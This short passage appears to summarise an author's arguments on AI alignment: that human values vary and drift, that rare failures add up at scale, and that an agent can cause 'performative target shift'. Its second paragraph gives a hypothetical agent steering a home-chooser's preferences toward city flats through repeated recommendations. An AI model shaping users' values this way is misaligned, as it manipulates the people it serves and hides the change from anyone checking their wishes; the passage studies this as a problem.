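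Großmann argues that human values don't provide a single, unchanging target because they differ between people and change over time. Großmann concedes that AI systems can achieve narrow, well-defined objectives under restricted conditions, and that the mathematical results on the limits of verifying alignment concern worst cases. But Großmann argues against settling for approximate success because rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses fails a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day.

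Gradual changes in people's values are mainly a reason for an agent to keep asking what they want. The problem is harder when the agent itself causes the changes, which Großmann calls performative target shift. Suppose an agent keeps recommending city flats to the home-chooser, who comes to prefer the city even with a car. The recommendations would then be good by the person's new utility function but bad by the old one, and asking again would reveal only the new one.
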